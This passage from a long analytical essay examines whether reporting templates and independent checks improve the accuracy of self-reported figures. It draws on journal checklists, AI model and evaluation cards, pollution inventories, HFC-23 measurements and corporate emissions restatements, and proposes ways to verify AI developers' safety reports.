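This was not a randomised trial, and the checklist may not account for all of the improvement. The journals had put considerable work into it and encouraged authors to complete it, and their editors and reviewers were probably paying more attention to these items too. *PLOS ONE* may have lacked that effort and attention. In a separate analysis, *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* scored papers automatically and found that *Nature*'s average rose by nearly two points over a few years around the introduction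 of the checklist. The journal *PNAS* published several reports calling for more rigour, but its average rose only from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019.

Authors could satisfy the *Nature* checklist by stating that they had not taken a precaution, and this was the most common way to comply. After the change, 42 papers reported using blinding and 73 reported not using it. For sample size, 27 papers reported a calculation and 90 reported that there had been none. Readers might have hoped for stronger experiments, but they now knew about these weaknesses. Such an admission is also more believable than a claim to have taken the precaution, since authors have little reason to invent it.

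The rise in papers claiming to have used blinding, from 4% to 23%, is harder to interpret. Researchers may have started blinding more often, or started mentioning what they had always done. A few may have ticked a box and falsely claimed blinding in the paper. The assessors read only the papers, so they could not tell which had happened. None of these studies compared the papers with laboratory records, so none can show whether a checklist makes a paper more accurate.

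### What readers make of a blank

Even if a template doesn't make authors more truthful, it might protect readers by leaving a visible gap where information is missing. This works only if readers draw the right conclusion from the gap.

Economists have a theory that buyers should infer low quality from a seller's silence. Suppose a seller knows a product's quality, from 1 to 5, and can reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A seller with a 5 will reveal it. Buyers then know that silence means 4 or less, so a seller with a 4 does better to reveal it too. The same reasoning applies to 3 and then to 2, until only sellers with a 1 stay silent. If everyone reasons like this, silence is as informative as disclosure, and nobody needs a law against omissions.

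*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in the laboratory. One player saw a secret number and chose whether to report it. The other player guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the first earned more for a higher one. The players who knew the number reported high numbers and often withheld low ones. Withholding low numbers raised their earnings because many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high. Guessers became more sceptical if they learned the true number after each round.

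Readers of AI safety reports are in a worse position than these guessers, who at least knew that a number existed and that the other player had chosen to hide it. Someone reading the invented developer's second report may not know that there was ever a fifth category. A fixed field solves that problem, but the experiment suggests that many readers would still be too generous about the blank. Readers also rarely get the feedback that made the guessers more careful, since the withheld result may never come out. (Specialists may be more suspicious than the players in a laboratory game.)

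A better template would require developers to mark each missing result as "not tested", "tested but withheld" or "does not apply", and would show last year's figure beside it. Readers would be much less likely to assume the best if they saw "8 of 80 last year, not tested this year" than if they saw an empty box.

### Templates for AI evaluations

Model cards began in 2019 as a proposal for a short standard form for describing an AI model. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards*, examined cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least often, so the gaps were largest where a reader worried about safety would look first. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones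 or none, and found a moderate association with more downloads. If better cards do increase downloads, developers have a commercial reason to write fuller ones, but downloads don't measure whether a card is true.

For dangerous capabilities, the most relevant template is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) designed for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It asks for information under six headings:

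- the threat that the test is meant to shed light on
- how the testers built the test and graded the answers
- what they did to draw out the model's full ability
- how the model performed
- how people or other models performed on the same test
- how the developer interpreted the results.

These fields cover much of what an outsider needs to spot an inflated claim. For instance, if a developer says its model is no better than a novice, the novices' scores should appear under the fifth heading. STREAM is meant to give outsiders enough detail to judge how rigorous a test was. They would still need the records to check whether the reported scores are correct.

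*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shorter summary covering all kinds of evaluation. It lists the types of input and the languages tested, the score on each test with the scoring method and prompt style, any safety results, and any outside risk assessments. The paper includes example cards filled in from what developers had published. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists 63 languages and eleven tests of ability, but has "N.A" in every field for safety and outside assessment.

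This is useful because it makes the absence of safety results obvious. But "N.A" could mean that Alibaba ran no safety tests on this model, or that it ran some and did not publish them. Elsewhere on the card, the same mark means that a test wasn't run with a particular style of prompt. Dhar and colleagues also want each card to come with a form for challenging its claims, a named team that must reply, and published deadlines. This part of their proposal would do the most for accuracy, because a developer would have to correct its report if a challenge proved right.

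Developers have largely ignored earlier reporting forms, so Reuel and colleagues designed *Evaluation Cards* to be filled in mostly by software, from results and documents that are already public. They found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt or how much randomness the testers allowed in the answers. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported a result, the outside groups had supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers 0.0%. The typical benchmark (a standard test) had documentation for only 10.7% of the fields the researchers looked for.

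Reuel and colleagues warn that readers may take a high completeness score as a sign of quality, even though a developer could fully document a bad test or fill every field with errors. Ranking developers by completeness would make this worse by rewarding them for filling in fields regardless of what they write.

Their database also gives some evidence about accuracy. When more than one organisation had reported the same measurement, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of these differences may be mistakes or exaggerations, and others will have innocent causes, such as a different prompt. It is often impossible to tell which, because the settings are missing. The best argument for templates is that complete reports are much easier to check, even though they may still be false.

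### A template required by law

All these AI templates are voluntary, as is the G7's Hiroshima questionnaire. The European Union's AI Act, however, requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, following an official template. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The summaries show how AI companies respond to a compulsory template, although they do not cover safety tests.

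Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab had found 39 summaries, many of them new, and thought another 20 models should have had one. Summaries for some older models aren't due until 2027. The lab graded 38 of the summaries, mostly giving a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. These are one group's preliminary judgements, and some of the missing summaries may exist, since the lab found several of the 39 only by accident on obscure pages.

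The faults it describes are specific enough for anyone to check. The template has a question about which websites a company collected data from, and no company named them. Most companies said they had used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without giving the version. New versions come out regularly with different pages, so the answer is true but doesn't help a website owner find out whether a model was trained on their work. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter out illegal content, which would be true whether or not it did.

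Companies also had some freedom over which models a summary covered. OpenAI published one for the small GPT-5.6 Luna, but the lab could not find one for the flagship Sol. This may be legal if one model is derived from the other. Google used a single document for a family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones. The separate documents often revealed important differences between models in the same family.

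AIAL did make one comparison with outside records, and found that none of the data sources at the centre of current lawsuits over AI training appeared in the summaries. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly collecting its users' comments, and Anthropic's summary does not list the websites it collected from. This shows how a company can avoid a damaging answer by being vague, without saying anything false. It does not prove that the summary is wrong, because a lawsuit is only an allegation.

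Making the forms a legal requirement seems to have increased the number published, but they are still not filled in properly. A safety template would probably have the same problem unless it allowed only specific answers, such as a version identifier for "Which version of Common Crawl?" and a count for "How many requests did the model comply with?"

### A trial that would measure accuracy

No study seems to have measured whether a template makes AI safety reports more accurate. It would not be especially difficult to do.

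Researchers could give people who write evaluation reports professionally the full records of a finished safety test. The records would include awkward facts: a category the testers dropped halfway through, a bad run they repeated with different settings, and some answers the automatic grader marked incorrectly. To imitate the pressure inside a company, the writers would receive a bonus if readers concluded that the model was safe.

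One group would write reports without a template, a second would use a template, and a third would use the same template knowing that somebody would compare a random fifth of their answers with the records. Assessors who had the records but didn't know which group had written each report would mark every statement as supported, overstated or false. They would count omissions separately, to keep completeness distinct from accuracy. Ordinary readers would then estimate from each report how often the model complied with harmful requests, and the researchers would compare those estimates with the true rate.

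Suppose 30% of the freely written reports contained a false or overstated claim about the main result, and the researchers wanted to detect a fall to 15%. They would need about 120 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance threshold. The few dozen in the writing-template trial would be far too few.

If the method worked in this setting, developers could try it on real system cards. There are too few large developers to assign whole companies at random, but a single card can contain dozens of evaluations. A developer could use the template for a random half of them, then let an outsider recount the results of all of them from its stored records. Staff might carry good habits from the template half to the other, which would make the template look less effective than it was. The recount would still show how many of the published figures were wrong.

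## Pollution and greenhouse gas inventories: reported figures against measured air

The checklist studies could not establish whether a paper's findings were true, because its authors kept the laboratory records. Polluters have less control over the evidence, because their emissions mix into air that other people can sample. Outsiders can therefore sometimes check the emissions that a factory or country reports against independent measurements.

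The United States has required industrial sites to report their toxic releases since the late 1980s. By 1 July each year, factories, mines, power stations and waste sites that handle more than a threshold amount of any of about 770 listed chemicals must file a report with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They report how many pounds of each chemical they released into the air, water and land, and how much they sent elsewhere as waste. The agency publishes the figures for each site in the Toxics Release Inventory.

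### Reasonable estimates

Plants often estimate these releases rather than measure them. According to EPA's *TRI Data Quality Process*, the law does not require plants to monitor anything for the inventory. A plant may already have suitable measurements, for instance because another regulation requires them. If not, it must make "reasonable estimates", for example by multiplying its output by a standard rate of release.

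Another way to estimate emissions is to subtract the amount of a chemical that leaves a plant in products and waste from the amount that came in, and assume that the rest escaped. A National Academies committee concluded in *Accuracy of Toxic Chemical Release Estimates* that this method is generally too imprecise to check a plant's figures. One plant made 5 million pounds of ethylene a day and could account for all but 1% of it, or 50,000 pounds. Its estimated emissions, which monitoring confirmed, were 191 pounds. For two other plants, the subtraction gave combined emissions of minus 189,000 pounds, which is impossible.

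Rare failures of AI models raise the same difficulty. If an automated grader wrongly flags 1% of 5 million harmless conversations, its 50,000 false alarms will far outnumber 191 real failures. A developer that wants to report such a low rate needs people to read the flagged conversations, or a much better grader.

EPA checks the filings in two rounds. In summer, it contacts the plants with the largest releases and the largest changes since the previous year. In spring, it looks for unusual patterns, such as a plant that stores large amounts of a volatile chemical but reports almost none escaping, or one that reports exactly the same figure two years in a row. It also contacts plants that filed last year but not this year, and asks them to file or show a valid reason for stopping. A similar routine would have caught the invented developer's missing category at once.

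The agency also compares the filings with records that plants submit under other laws. The cleverest comparison in EPA's *TRI Connections* is probably the one that uses electronic manifests for hazardous waste shipments, because each manifest names both the sender and the recipient. If a plant received a listed chemical but left it out of its filing, the agency asks why. In the 2023 data, EPA found almost 2,000 possible errors, about 40% of them by comparing records across programmes. Plants responded with about 1,000 corrections or late reports and withdrew about 50 forms.

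AI developers could allow the same kind of comparison. If every outside group that tests a model before release published a dated list of the tests it ran, even without the results, readers could see whether any were missing from the system card.

These comparisons are limited because plants also supply much of the other data. If an engineer uses the same wrong release rate in two filings, the filings will still pass the comparison.

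### Air monitors and first digits

De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the inventory with readings from EPA's air monitors. Plants had reported large falls in their emissions to air, but the monitors did not always show similar falls in the concentrations of the chemicals. This suggests that some reports were inaccurate but does not prove it, because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic, businesses too small to report, and sources upwind.

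They also applied a test that needs only the numbers themselves. In many large collections of figures, far more begin with a 1 than with a 9. If a plant's emissions start at 100 pounds and grow by 10% a year, they take more than seven years to reach 200 pounds, and the figure begins with a 1 all that time. It begins with a 9 for only about a year, while emissions grow from 900 to 1,000 pounds. Benford's law gives the expected share of figures that begin with each digit *d* as log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*). The table compares these shares with those for a set of refusal rates that all lie between 90% and 99%.

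| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benford's law | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Refusal rates of 90% to 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

De Marchi and Hamilton expected the figures plants reported for a chemical to begin with low digits more often than high ones if the chemical's monitored concentrations did. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not follow this pattern. De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not giving accurate estimates for these two chemicals.

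*Validity and Self-Reported Data* (Long, Stretesky and colleagues, 2023) recommends the first-digit test for self-reported data that would otherwise go unchecked. The test cannot show which plants' figures were wrong, in which direction, or why. The paper uses "misreporting" for both fraud and honest error, and the test cannot distinguish them. Engineers who round to convenient numbers can also distort the pattern of first digits.

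A good fit with Benford's law doesn't prove that the figures are true, either. *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) examined total releases from 7,684 sites, in amounts from 1 pound to more than 885 million. On average, the share of each first digit was within about a third of a percentage point of what the law predicts. The researchers took this to mean that the inventory has no widespread errors or manipulation, which goes too far. A site's total adds up all its chemicals, so it can hide problems with the figure for one of them. And if every plant reported exactly half of what it released, the first digits would follow the law just as closely.

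Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, found that plants' lead figures became significantly more accurate after the reporting rules changed in 2001. They judged accuracy by how closely the digits in the figures followed Benford's law. The improvement was puzzling because the chance of an audit and the likely penalty for misreporting had both apparently fallen. They attribute it to companies having to invest in their own organisation to meet the rule's specific requirements, and to growing public awareness of the dangers of lead. That is plausible, though a change in which plants report, or in how they round, could also shift the digits. If they are right, a detailed rule about what to record may improve AI safety reports even where inspections are rare.

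Benford's law itself does not work for most AI safety figures. It suits numbers that spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, as toxic releases do. A refusal rate cannot exceed 100%, and a good model's rates may all begin with a 9, so the test would wrongly suggest that an honest developer had made up its figures. The law might suit counts, such as the number of flagged conversations in each country each month, if a developer published enough of them.

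Simple arithmetic works better for percentages. A rate out of 80 requests must be a multiple of 1.25%, so 10% and 11.25% are possible but 10.7% is not. Anyone who knows the number of requests can check this.

### New method, new history

Governments report their countries' greenhouse gas emissions under the UN climate treaty. They use common tables, so a reader can find a figure such as methane from cattle in the same place for different countries. They also state the method behind each figure. Most figures are estimates, typically an amount of activity (tonnes of coal burned, number of cows) multiplied by an emission rate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN scientific body, sorts the methods into tiers, from default rates in Tier 1 to detailed measurements or models in Tier 3. Teams of outside experts review the submissions.

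Improving a method can distort the trend in reported emissions. If a country moves to a more accurate method that happens to give lower figures, its emissions will appear to drop in the year of the change. The remedy is to recalculate the earlier years using the new method. The GHG Management Institute's *Time Series Consistency and Recalculations*, a lesson for people who compile inventories, tells them to recalculate the entire series, not just recent years. The institute's *Consistency*, which is training material for reviewers, tells them to check whether a country has changed a method, whether it has applied the change to every year, and whether it has acknowledged and explained any remaining inconsistency.

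Sometimes the data needed to redo the early years do not exist. Witi, Romano and colleagues (2019), in *Time Series Consistency*, a chapter of the IPCC's guidelines, offer several ways round this. The one most relevant to safety tests is the overlap method. A country works out some years by both methods, takes the average ratio between the two results, and multiplies its older figures by that ratio:

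y₀ = x₀ × [1 / (n − m + 1)] × Σ (yᵢ / xᵢ)

Here x₀ is the old figure for an early year and y₀ is its replacement. The country has results from both methods for the years m to n, with xᵢ from the old method and yᵢ from the new one. The average is the sum of the ratios for those years divided by the number of years, n − m + 1.

Witi and colleagues give the example of an imaginary country, Godonia, whose new method for estimating methane from charcoal production only works from 2004 onwards.

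| Year | Old method | New method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 4,100 | no data | |
| 2004 | 4,200 | 4,035 | 0.96 |
| 2005 | 4,800 | 4,598 | 0.96 |
| 2006 | 4,900 | 4,410 | 0.90 |
| 2007 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 0.90 |
| 2008 | 4,800 | 4,320 | 0.90 |
| 2009 | 4,900 | 4,513 | 0.92 |
| 2010 | 5,000 | 4,790 | 0.96 |

The seven ratios average 0.93, so the figure for 2003 becomes 4,100 × 0.93 = 3,813. On the recalculated series, Godonia's emissions rose by 6% in 2004, from 3,813 to 4,035. If Godonia had switched methods that year without recalculating the 2003 figure, its emissions would have seemed to fall by 2%, from 4,100 to 4,035.

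The ratio would have been 0.90 if 2006 had been the only year of overlap, and 0.96 if it had been 2004. Witi and colleagues therefore prefer several years of overlap, and they advise against the method if the ratio is inconsistent. If the difference between the two results is steady instead, a country can add or subtract that difference. Compilers should also understand why the methods disagree and make sure that the new one is more accurate.

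Another rule in the chapter would suit AI reports. When a country adds a category to its inventory, it should estimate those emissions for every year since they began. Similarly, a developer that adds harmful requests written as poems to its tests would run them on its previous models.

The other rule covers plants that destroy some of the gas they create. The country should estimate the amounts created and destroyed separately, then subtract. A developer could likewise report how often its model complies with harmful requests and how many of those answers a separate filter blocks. A reader cannot tell from the final rate of harmful answers alone whether the model or the filter improved.

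### Replacing a safety test

Suppose a developer's standard test has become too easy. Last year's model complied with 40 of the test's 400 harmful requests (10%), and this year's complied with 20 (5%). The developer writes 400 harder requests and, for one year, runs both tests on the same model. This year's model complies with 60 of the harder requests (15%). That is three times its rate on the old test (15 / 5 = 3), so last year's figure becomes 10% × 3 = 30%. The recalculated figures suggest that the failure rate has halved, from 30% to 15%, whereas comparing the original 10% with this year's 15% would suggest that it had risen.

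That conclusion depends on the ratio being about the same for both models, which there is good reason to doubt. Developers train their models to refuse the kinds of request they already know about. If this year's model was trained heavily on requests like those in the old test, it would do better on that test than on the new one, which would raise the ratio. Last year's model may have had no such training. If anyone had given it the harder test, it might have complied with only 64 of the 400 requests.

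| | Old test | Harder test | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year's model | 5% | 15% | 3 |
| Last year's model, by the overlap method | 10% | 30% | 3 (assumed) |
| Last year's model, if someone had tested it | 10% | 16% | 1.6 |

In that case almost nothing has changed, yet the recalculated series shows a large improvement. The error also favours the developer, because training more narrowly for the old test raises the ratio and makes last year's model look worse in retrospect.

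The ratio is also uncertain when there are few failures. With 20 failures on one test and 60 on the other, chance alone means the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8 to 4.9. If the model passes the entire old test, the ratio can't be calculated, because the developer would have to divide by zero. This will happen often, since developers tend to replace a test when their models have stopped failing it.

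An AI developer that has kept last year's model can give it the new test, as OpenAI does, and then it doesn't need the formula. Godonia can't do the same, because nobody can go back to 2003 to measure charcoal kilns. A developer needs the overlap method only when the old model is no longer available. It should then run both tests on several models, including its smaller ones, and publish each ratio. If the ratios range from 1.6 to 3, it would do better to start a new series and mark the break clearly.

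### The gas that was still in the air

Recalculation makes a country's figures consistent with one another, but not necessarily correct. The clearest example is HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and industrial raw material. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate more than 12,000 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Chemical plants can burn it instead of releasing it. China, which made 68% of the world's HCFC-22 in 2017, reported cutting its HFC-23 emissions by 45% in 2015, 93% in 2016 and 98% in 2017. India ordered its producers to burn their HFC-23 from October 2016.

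Emissions of HFC-23 are unusually easy to check with air measurements. Most of the gas comes from one industrial process, and it lasts for more than 200 years, so nearly all of what anyone releases stays in the atmosphere and can be measured. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, used readings from five remote stations in Ireland, California, Barbados, American Samoa and Tasmania. They worked out how much HFC-23 must have entered the air each year to produce those readings, using a model that divides the atmosphere into 12 boxes.

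Rough arithmetic comes close to their answer. One part per trillion of HFC-23 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 12,400 tonnes. In 2018 the concentration was growing by 1.1 parts per trillion a year, or about 13,600 tonnes. The air already held 31.1 parts per trillion, of which roughly one part in 228 breaks down each year, so about another 1,700 tonnes must have been emitted to replace that loss, for a total of about 15,300 tonnes. Their full calculation gives 15,900, plus or minus 900, the highest figure on record at the time.

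To calculate the reported side of the comparison, Stanley and colleagues multiplied the amount of HCFC-22 that developing countries reported making by the rate at which plants generate HFC-23. They then subtracted the HFC-23 those countries reported destroying and added the emissions that developed countries reported. The table shows their results for 2014 and 2017. The figures for later years are from *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) by TEAP, the technical panel that advises the countries in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that now controls HFC-23. TEAP's figures for reported emissions cover only by-product gas from chemical plants.

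| Year | Tonnes, from countries' reports | Tonnes, from the air |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 20,800 | 14,500 |
| 2017 | 2,400 | 14,900 |
| 2023 | 959 | 14,000 |
| 2024 | 1,003 | 14,000 |

According to the reports, emissions should have nearly vanished between 2014 and 2017, but in the air they rose slightly. The two kinds of estimate had agreed well until about 2012, so the air method itself is unlikely to be at fault. (The reports gave too high a figure in 2014, probably because some plants kept burning the gas after an international scheme stopped paying them to.)

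Stanley and colleagues calculated that if China's cuts were real, developed countries' emissions of the gas would have had to rise by 780% between 2015 and 2017, or India's by 690%, to explain the measurements. They thought it more likely that the reported cuts had not fully happened, that somebody was making HCFC-22 without reporting it, or both.

An earlier study had noticed that emissions dipped between 2014 and 2016, when China said it was making its cuts. But emissions fell by only about 1,600 tonnes, when China's programme alone should have cut them by about 13,000. A 6.3% fall in HCFC-22 production over those years could account for the dip. Anyone who checked only whether emissions had fallen, and not by how much, would have accepted the reports.

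A station closer to the source can help show where the gas comes from. *Response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) used readings from Gosan in South Korea to estimate that eastern China released 5,600 tonnes in 2023. China reported 900 tonnes for the whole country that year. That difference accounts for about 40% of the global gap. Much of the rest is unexplained because regional estimates cover only 43% of global emissions. There have been none since 2019 for Argentina, India, Mexico, Russia or the United States.

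India reported exactly zero emissions every year from 2021 to 2024. This may be true if its plants capture or burn all the gas, but there are no air measurements to confirm it, and EPA would ask an American factory about a figure that stayed the same every year.

The gas could also come from uncounted sources. Adam, Western and colleagues (2024), in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, estimated that sources without a direct link to HCFC-22 production explain only a minor part of the gap, though the size of that part is very uncertain. TEAP put all the other sources it could identify at 500 to 2,500 tonnes a year. Even after including these, the panel cannot explain about 10,000 tonnes a year, and it questions whether countries' reports are complete.

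The Paris Agreement requires countries to submit a transparency report every two years, with the first due by the end of 2024 and the second by the end of 2026. These reports are a second source of HFC-23 figures, but TEAP found that the figures in climate reports are often not comparable with those that countries send to the Montreal Protocol. Countries use different methods, and some do not subtract the gas they destroy or collect for use as a raw material, so putting the figures in common tables does little to make them comparable.

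The gap has remained since it was discovered. Talks about it were among the most heated at the treaty's 2024 meeting, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations. The countries later invited those with HCFC-22 plants to explain their methods voluntarily, and TEAP lists only four parties that sent further information. The treaty requires countries to destroy HFC-23 "to the extent practicable", and Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* reported that any action may depend on what those words mean. A country that released thousands of tonnes could argue that it had done what was practicable, but it would have a harder time defending a report of 900 tonnes if the true figure were 5,600.

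### A measurement the developer does not make

Methane is much harder to check than HFC-23. It comes from wetlands, cattle, rice fields, landfills and gas wells, and most of it breaks down within a couple of decades, so a global measurement cannot show whose report was wrong. Harm from AI models is more like methane, because security firms and the police see some of the damage, such as scams and break-ins, but often cannot tell which company's model was involved, or whether any was.

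Outside researchers can rerun a developer's tests, just as an inspector can sample the air at a factory fence. But an AI developer can see who is sending the requests and could give known testers a more cautious model.

A panel of ordinary users would be harder to recognise. Several thousand people could agree to share their conversations with an independent group, which would grade the answers by the developer's published rules. If the developer reported one harmful answer in every 10,000, then 100,000 of the panel's answers should contain about ten. Thirty would be far too many to explain by chance, but before disputing the reported rate, the group would have to rule out differences in grading and in what the panel's members asked about.

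Such a panel could check everyday failures like bad medical advice. But people who want help with a weapon or a cyberattack would not volunteer to join the panel, so for the most serious dangers, the developer may still have the only record of what the model did. Could anyone measure that kind of misuse without relying on the developer?

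## Corporate sustainability reports: restated figures and dropped targets

Outsiders have no independent measure of the most serious misuse of AI models, and they seldom have one of a single company's carbon emissions. But large companies have for years published sustainability reports, which cover environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters such as emissions, workplace injuries and who sits on the board. Anyone who keeps the old reports can compare them with the new ones.

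### What goes into an emissions figure

A company first chooses a reporting standard. For greenhouse gases this is usually the GHG Protocol, which sorts emissions into Scope 1 (the company's own furnaces and vehicles), Scope 2 (the power stations that make its electricity) and Scope 3 (its suppliers and customers). Many companies also answer a yearly questionnaire from CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that collects and scores the answers. More than 24,000 did so in 2023 (Aobdia, Köchling and colleagues, 2025, *Emissions Restatements after the SEC’s Request for Public Input on Climate-Related Disclosures*). CDP does not require outside verification.

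The company then draws a boundary around the operations it will count. It can count all emissions from the sites it controls, or a share of each site's emissions equal to its ownership stake. It also picks a base year against which to measure its progress.

Suppose a company runs three plants. It owns two of them outright and 40% of the third, which emits 400,000 tonnes every year. The other two together emitted 600,000 tonnes in 2018, 800,000 in 2019 (when orders were unusually high), and 600,000 again in 2025. If the company counts only its own share of the third plant's emissions, 160,000 tonnes, its total for 2025 is 760,000 tonnes instead of a million.

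| Base year figure | 2025 figure | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, all three plants: 1,000,000 | All three plants: 1,000,000 | none |
| 2019, all three plants: 1,200,000 | All three plants: 1,000,000 | −17% |
| 2018, all three plants: 1,000,000 | By ownership share: 760,000 | −24% |
| 2019, all three plants: 1,200,000 | By ownership share: 760,000 | −37% |

The plants emitted the same amount in 2025 as in 2018, yet the company can report a 37% cut using only accurate figures. If it had also counted by ownership share in 2018, it would have reported 760,000 tonnes for both years.

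A company can also move emissions outside its reporting boundary. A study described by CUHK Business School found that firms that voluntarily disclose their emissions were outsourcing some of them to suppliers, whose emissions the firms did not have to report. The researchers could not tell whether the firms did this knowingly.

### Checking a report against itself

Some faults are visible without any outside data. Garcia-Vega, Hoepner and colleagues (2023) compared the emissions totals that oil and gas companies gave CDP with the same companies' breakdowns by region or line of business. For 39% of the companies, the parts did not add up to the total, according to the Financial Times' *Why carbon emissions reports need handling with care*. In 2014, for example, Imperial Oil gave a total of 10.7 million tons, but its business lines added up to 50.7 million, according to Intelligize's *Shaky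 Accounting Calls Corporate Emissions Data Into Question*. The 40.0 million difference looks more like a typing error than an attempt to hide something, but nobody seems to have caught it before publication. The data company Clarity AI compared what 859 companies told CDP in 2022 with their annual reports and found that one in five had given different figures.

Some of the faults are deliberate. CDP's scores give companies a reason to look better than they are, and in *Unmasking Strategic Disclosure*, Callery and Perkins (2017) used several statistical methods to look for signs that companies were doing so. They found that companies tended to misrepresent their performance to raise their scores, without improving much in practice. Like the first-digit test for pollution figures, these methods give only weak evidence against any particular company.

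Vague statements are harder to catch because they contain no figures to add up. Bingler and colleagues built an index of "cheap talk", meaning vague climate commitments in company reports. The index rose by nearly 80% between 2010 and 2020, according to Altiorem's summary of their work, *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*. It was higher among companies that had joined voluntary disclosure frameworks, so joining one evidently does not prevent vagueness. The frameworks didn't necessarily cause it, since pressure over emissions might lead a company both to join one and to make vague promises.

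### What became of the 2020 targets

A target with a number and a date should be much easier to check. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies that had told CDP their targets for cutting emissions by 2020. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's Scope 1 or Scope 2 emissions. A target counted as "disappeared" if the company stopped mentioning it before the final report was due and had never said it was met.

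| Outcome | Companies | Issued a press release about it | Covered in the media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 (60.8%) | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 (8.5%) | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 (30.7%) | 0 | 0 |

By 2020, for example, Finnair's financial statements no longer mentioned its target for that year, and the company had set new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

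Some companies had a good reason, having replaced the old target with a more ambitious one. Jiang and colleagues therefore used the companies' published emissions to check the disappeared targets that were set in tonnes, and found that about 63% would have been missed. If the same share applied to all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, roughly 290 of the 1,041 (28%) fell short, more than three times the number that reported failure. Counting only the declared outcomes gives 633 successes out of 721, or 88%.

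The pandemic does not explain this, since only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020. The true number of dropped targets may be higher, because the study left out companies that had stopped answering CDP and counted a company that met one target and dropped another as having met its target. The successes are also self-reported, although the companies claiming them reported larger falls in emissions than the companies that failed.

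Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that had missed their targets, and only 26 of these acknowledged the miss. They found that missing a target had no significant effect on share prices, the tone of media coverage or the companies' environmental scores, although announcing a target had improved the coverage and the scores.

The media covered three of the failures, all of which the companies had admitted. Shares in two of these companies, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, performed 5.8% and 4.2% worse than expected over the days around the news. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a company may suffer more for admitting a failure than for letting a target lapse. Targets disappeared more often in countries where environmental disclosure was compulsory. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure to succeed may find it less damaging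 to drop a target than to miss it. A reporting law could remove that option by requiring companies to report on every target they have ever published.

### Correcting earlier years

Companies often have good reason to change an old figure. The GHG Protocol requires a restatement, a published correction of an earlier report's figure, if the company's boundary changes, or if it adopts a better method or finds a significant error. The company decides in advance how large a change must be to count as significant, and it is supposed to explain each restatement. Ordinary growth isn't a reason to restate, so a company whose emissions rise because it makes more steel has to show the increase.

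The rule on boundaries applies to both purchases and sales. If a company that emits a million tonnes buys a plant that emits 300,000, its emissions appear to rise by 30% unless it adds the plant's emissions to its figures for earlier years. If it later sells the plant, its emissions appear to fall by 23% unless it removes the plant's emissions from those figures. Gipper, Sampson and Shi (2026), in *Do Firms Manipulate Their Carbon Emissions Reporting?*, found that companies were more likely to restate past emissions in years when they had merged with another business and less likely in years when they had sold one, so they tended to apply the rule when it made their emissions trend look better.

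Restatements are common. *Widespread Revisions of Self-Reported Emissions by Major U.S. Corporations*, by Lauren Cohen, Ethan Rouen and Kunal Sachdeva, compared the figures companies first published with later figures for the same years. Harvey (2025) reported in *US companies routinely underestimate their emissions* that the published version covers 724 companies from 2010 to 2024, and that they had changed 58% of the figures. Holder reported in *Over two-thirds of FTSE 100 firms revised their climate data in 2025* that over two-thirds of Britain's 100 largest listed companies revised some of their sustainability data that year.

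In the American study, the emissions that companies had left out came to more than twice the amount they had overstated, and changes of method did not explain the revisions. If the mistakes were random, upward and downward corrections would roughly balance. Some of the underreporting may be dishonest, but inexperience could also explain it, because a company still learning to count its emissions is more likely to miss a source than to include one that doesn't exist.

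### Care or error?

A restatement shows that the old figure was wrong, or at least out of date, and that somebody rechecked it. The number of restatements depends heavily on how thoroughly companies recheck their figures.

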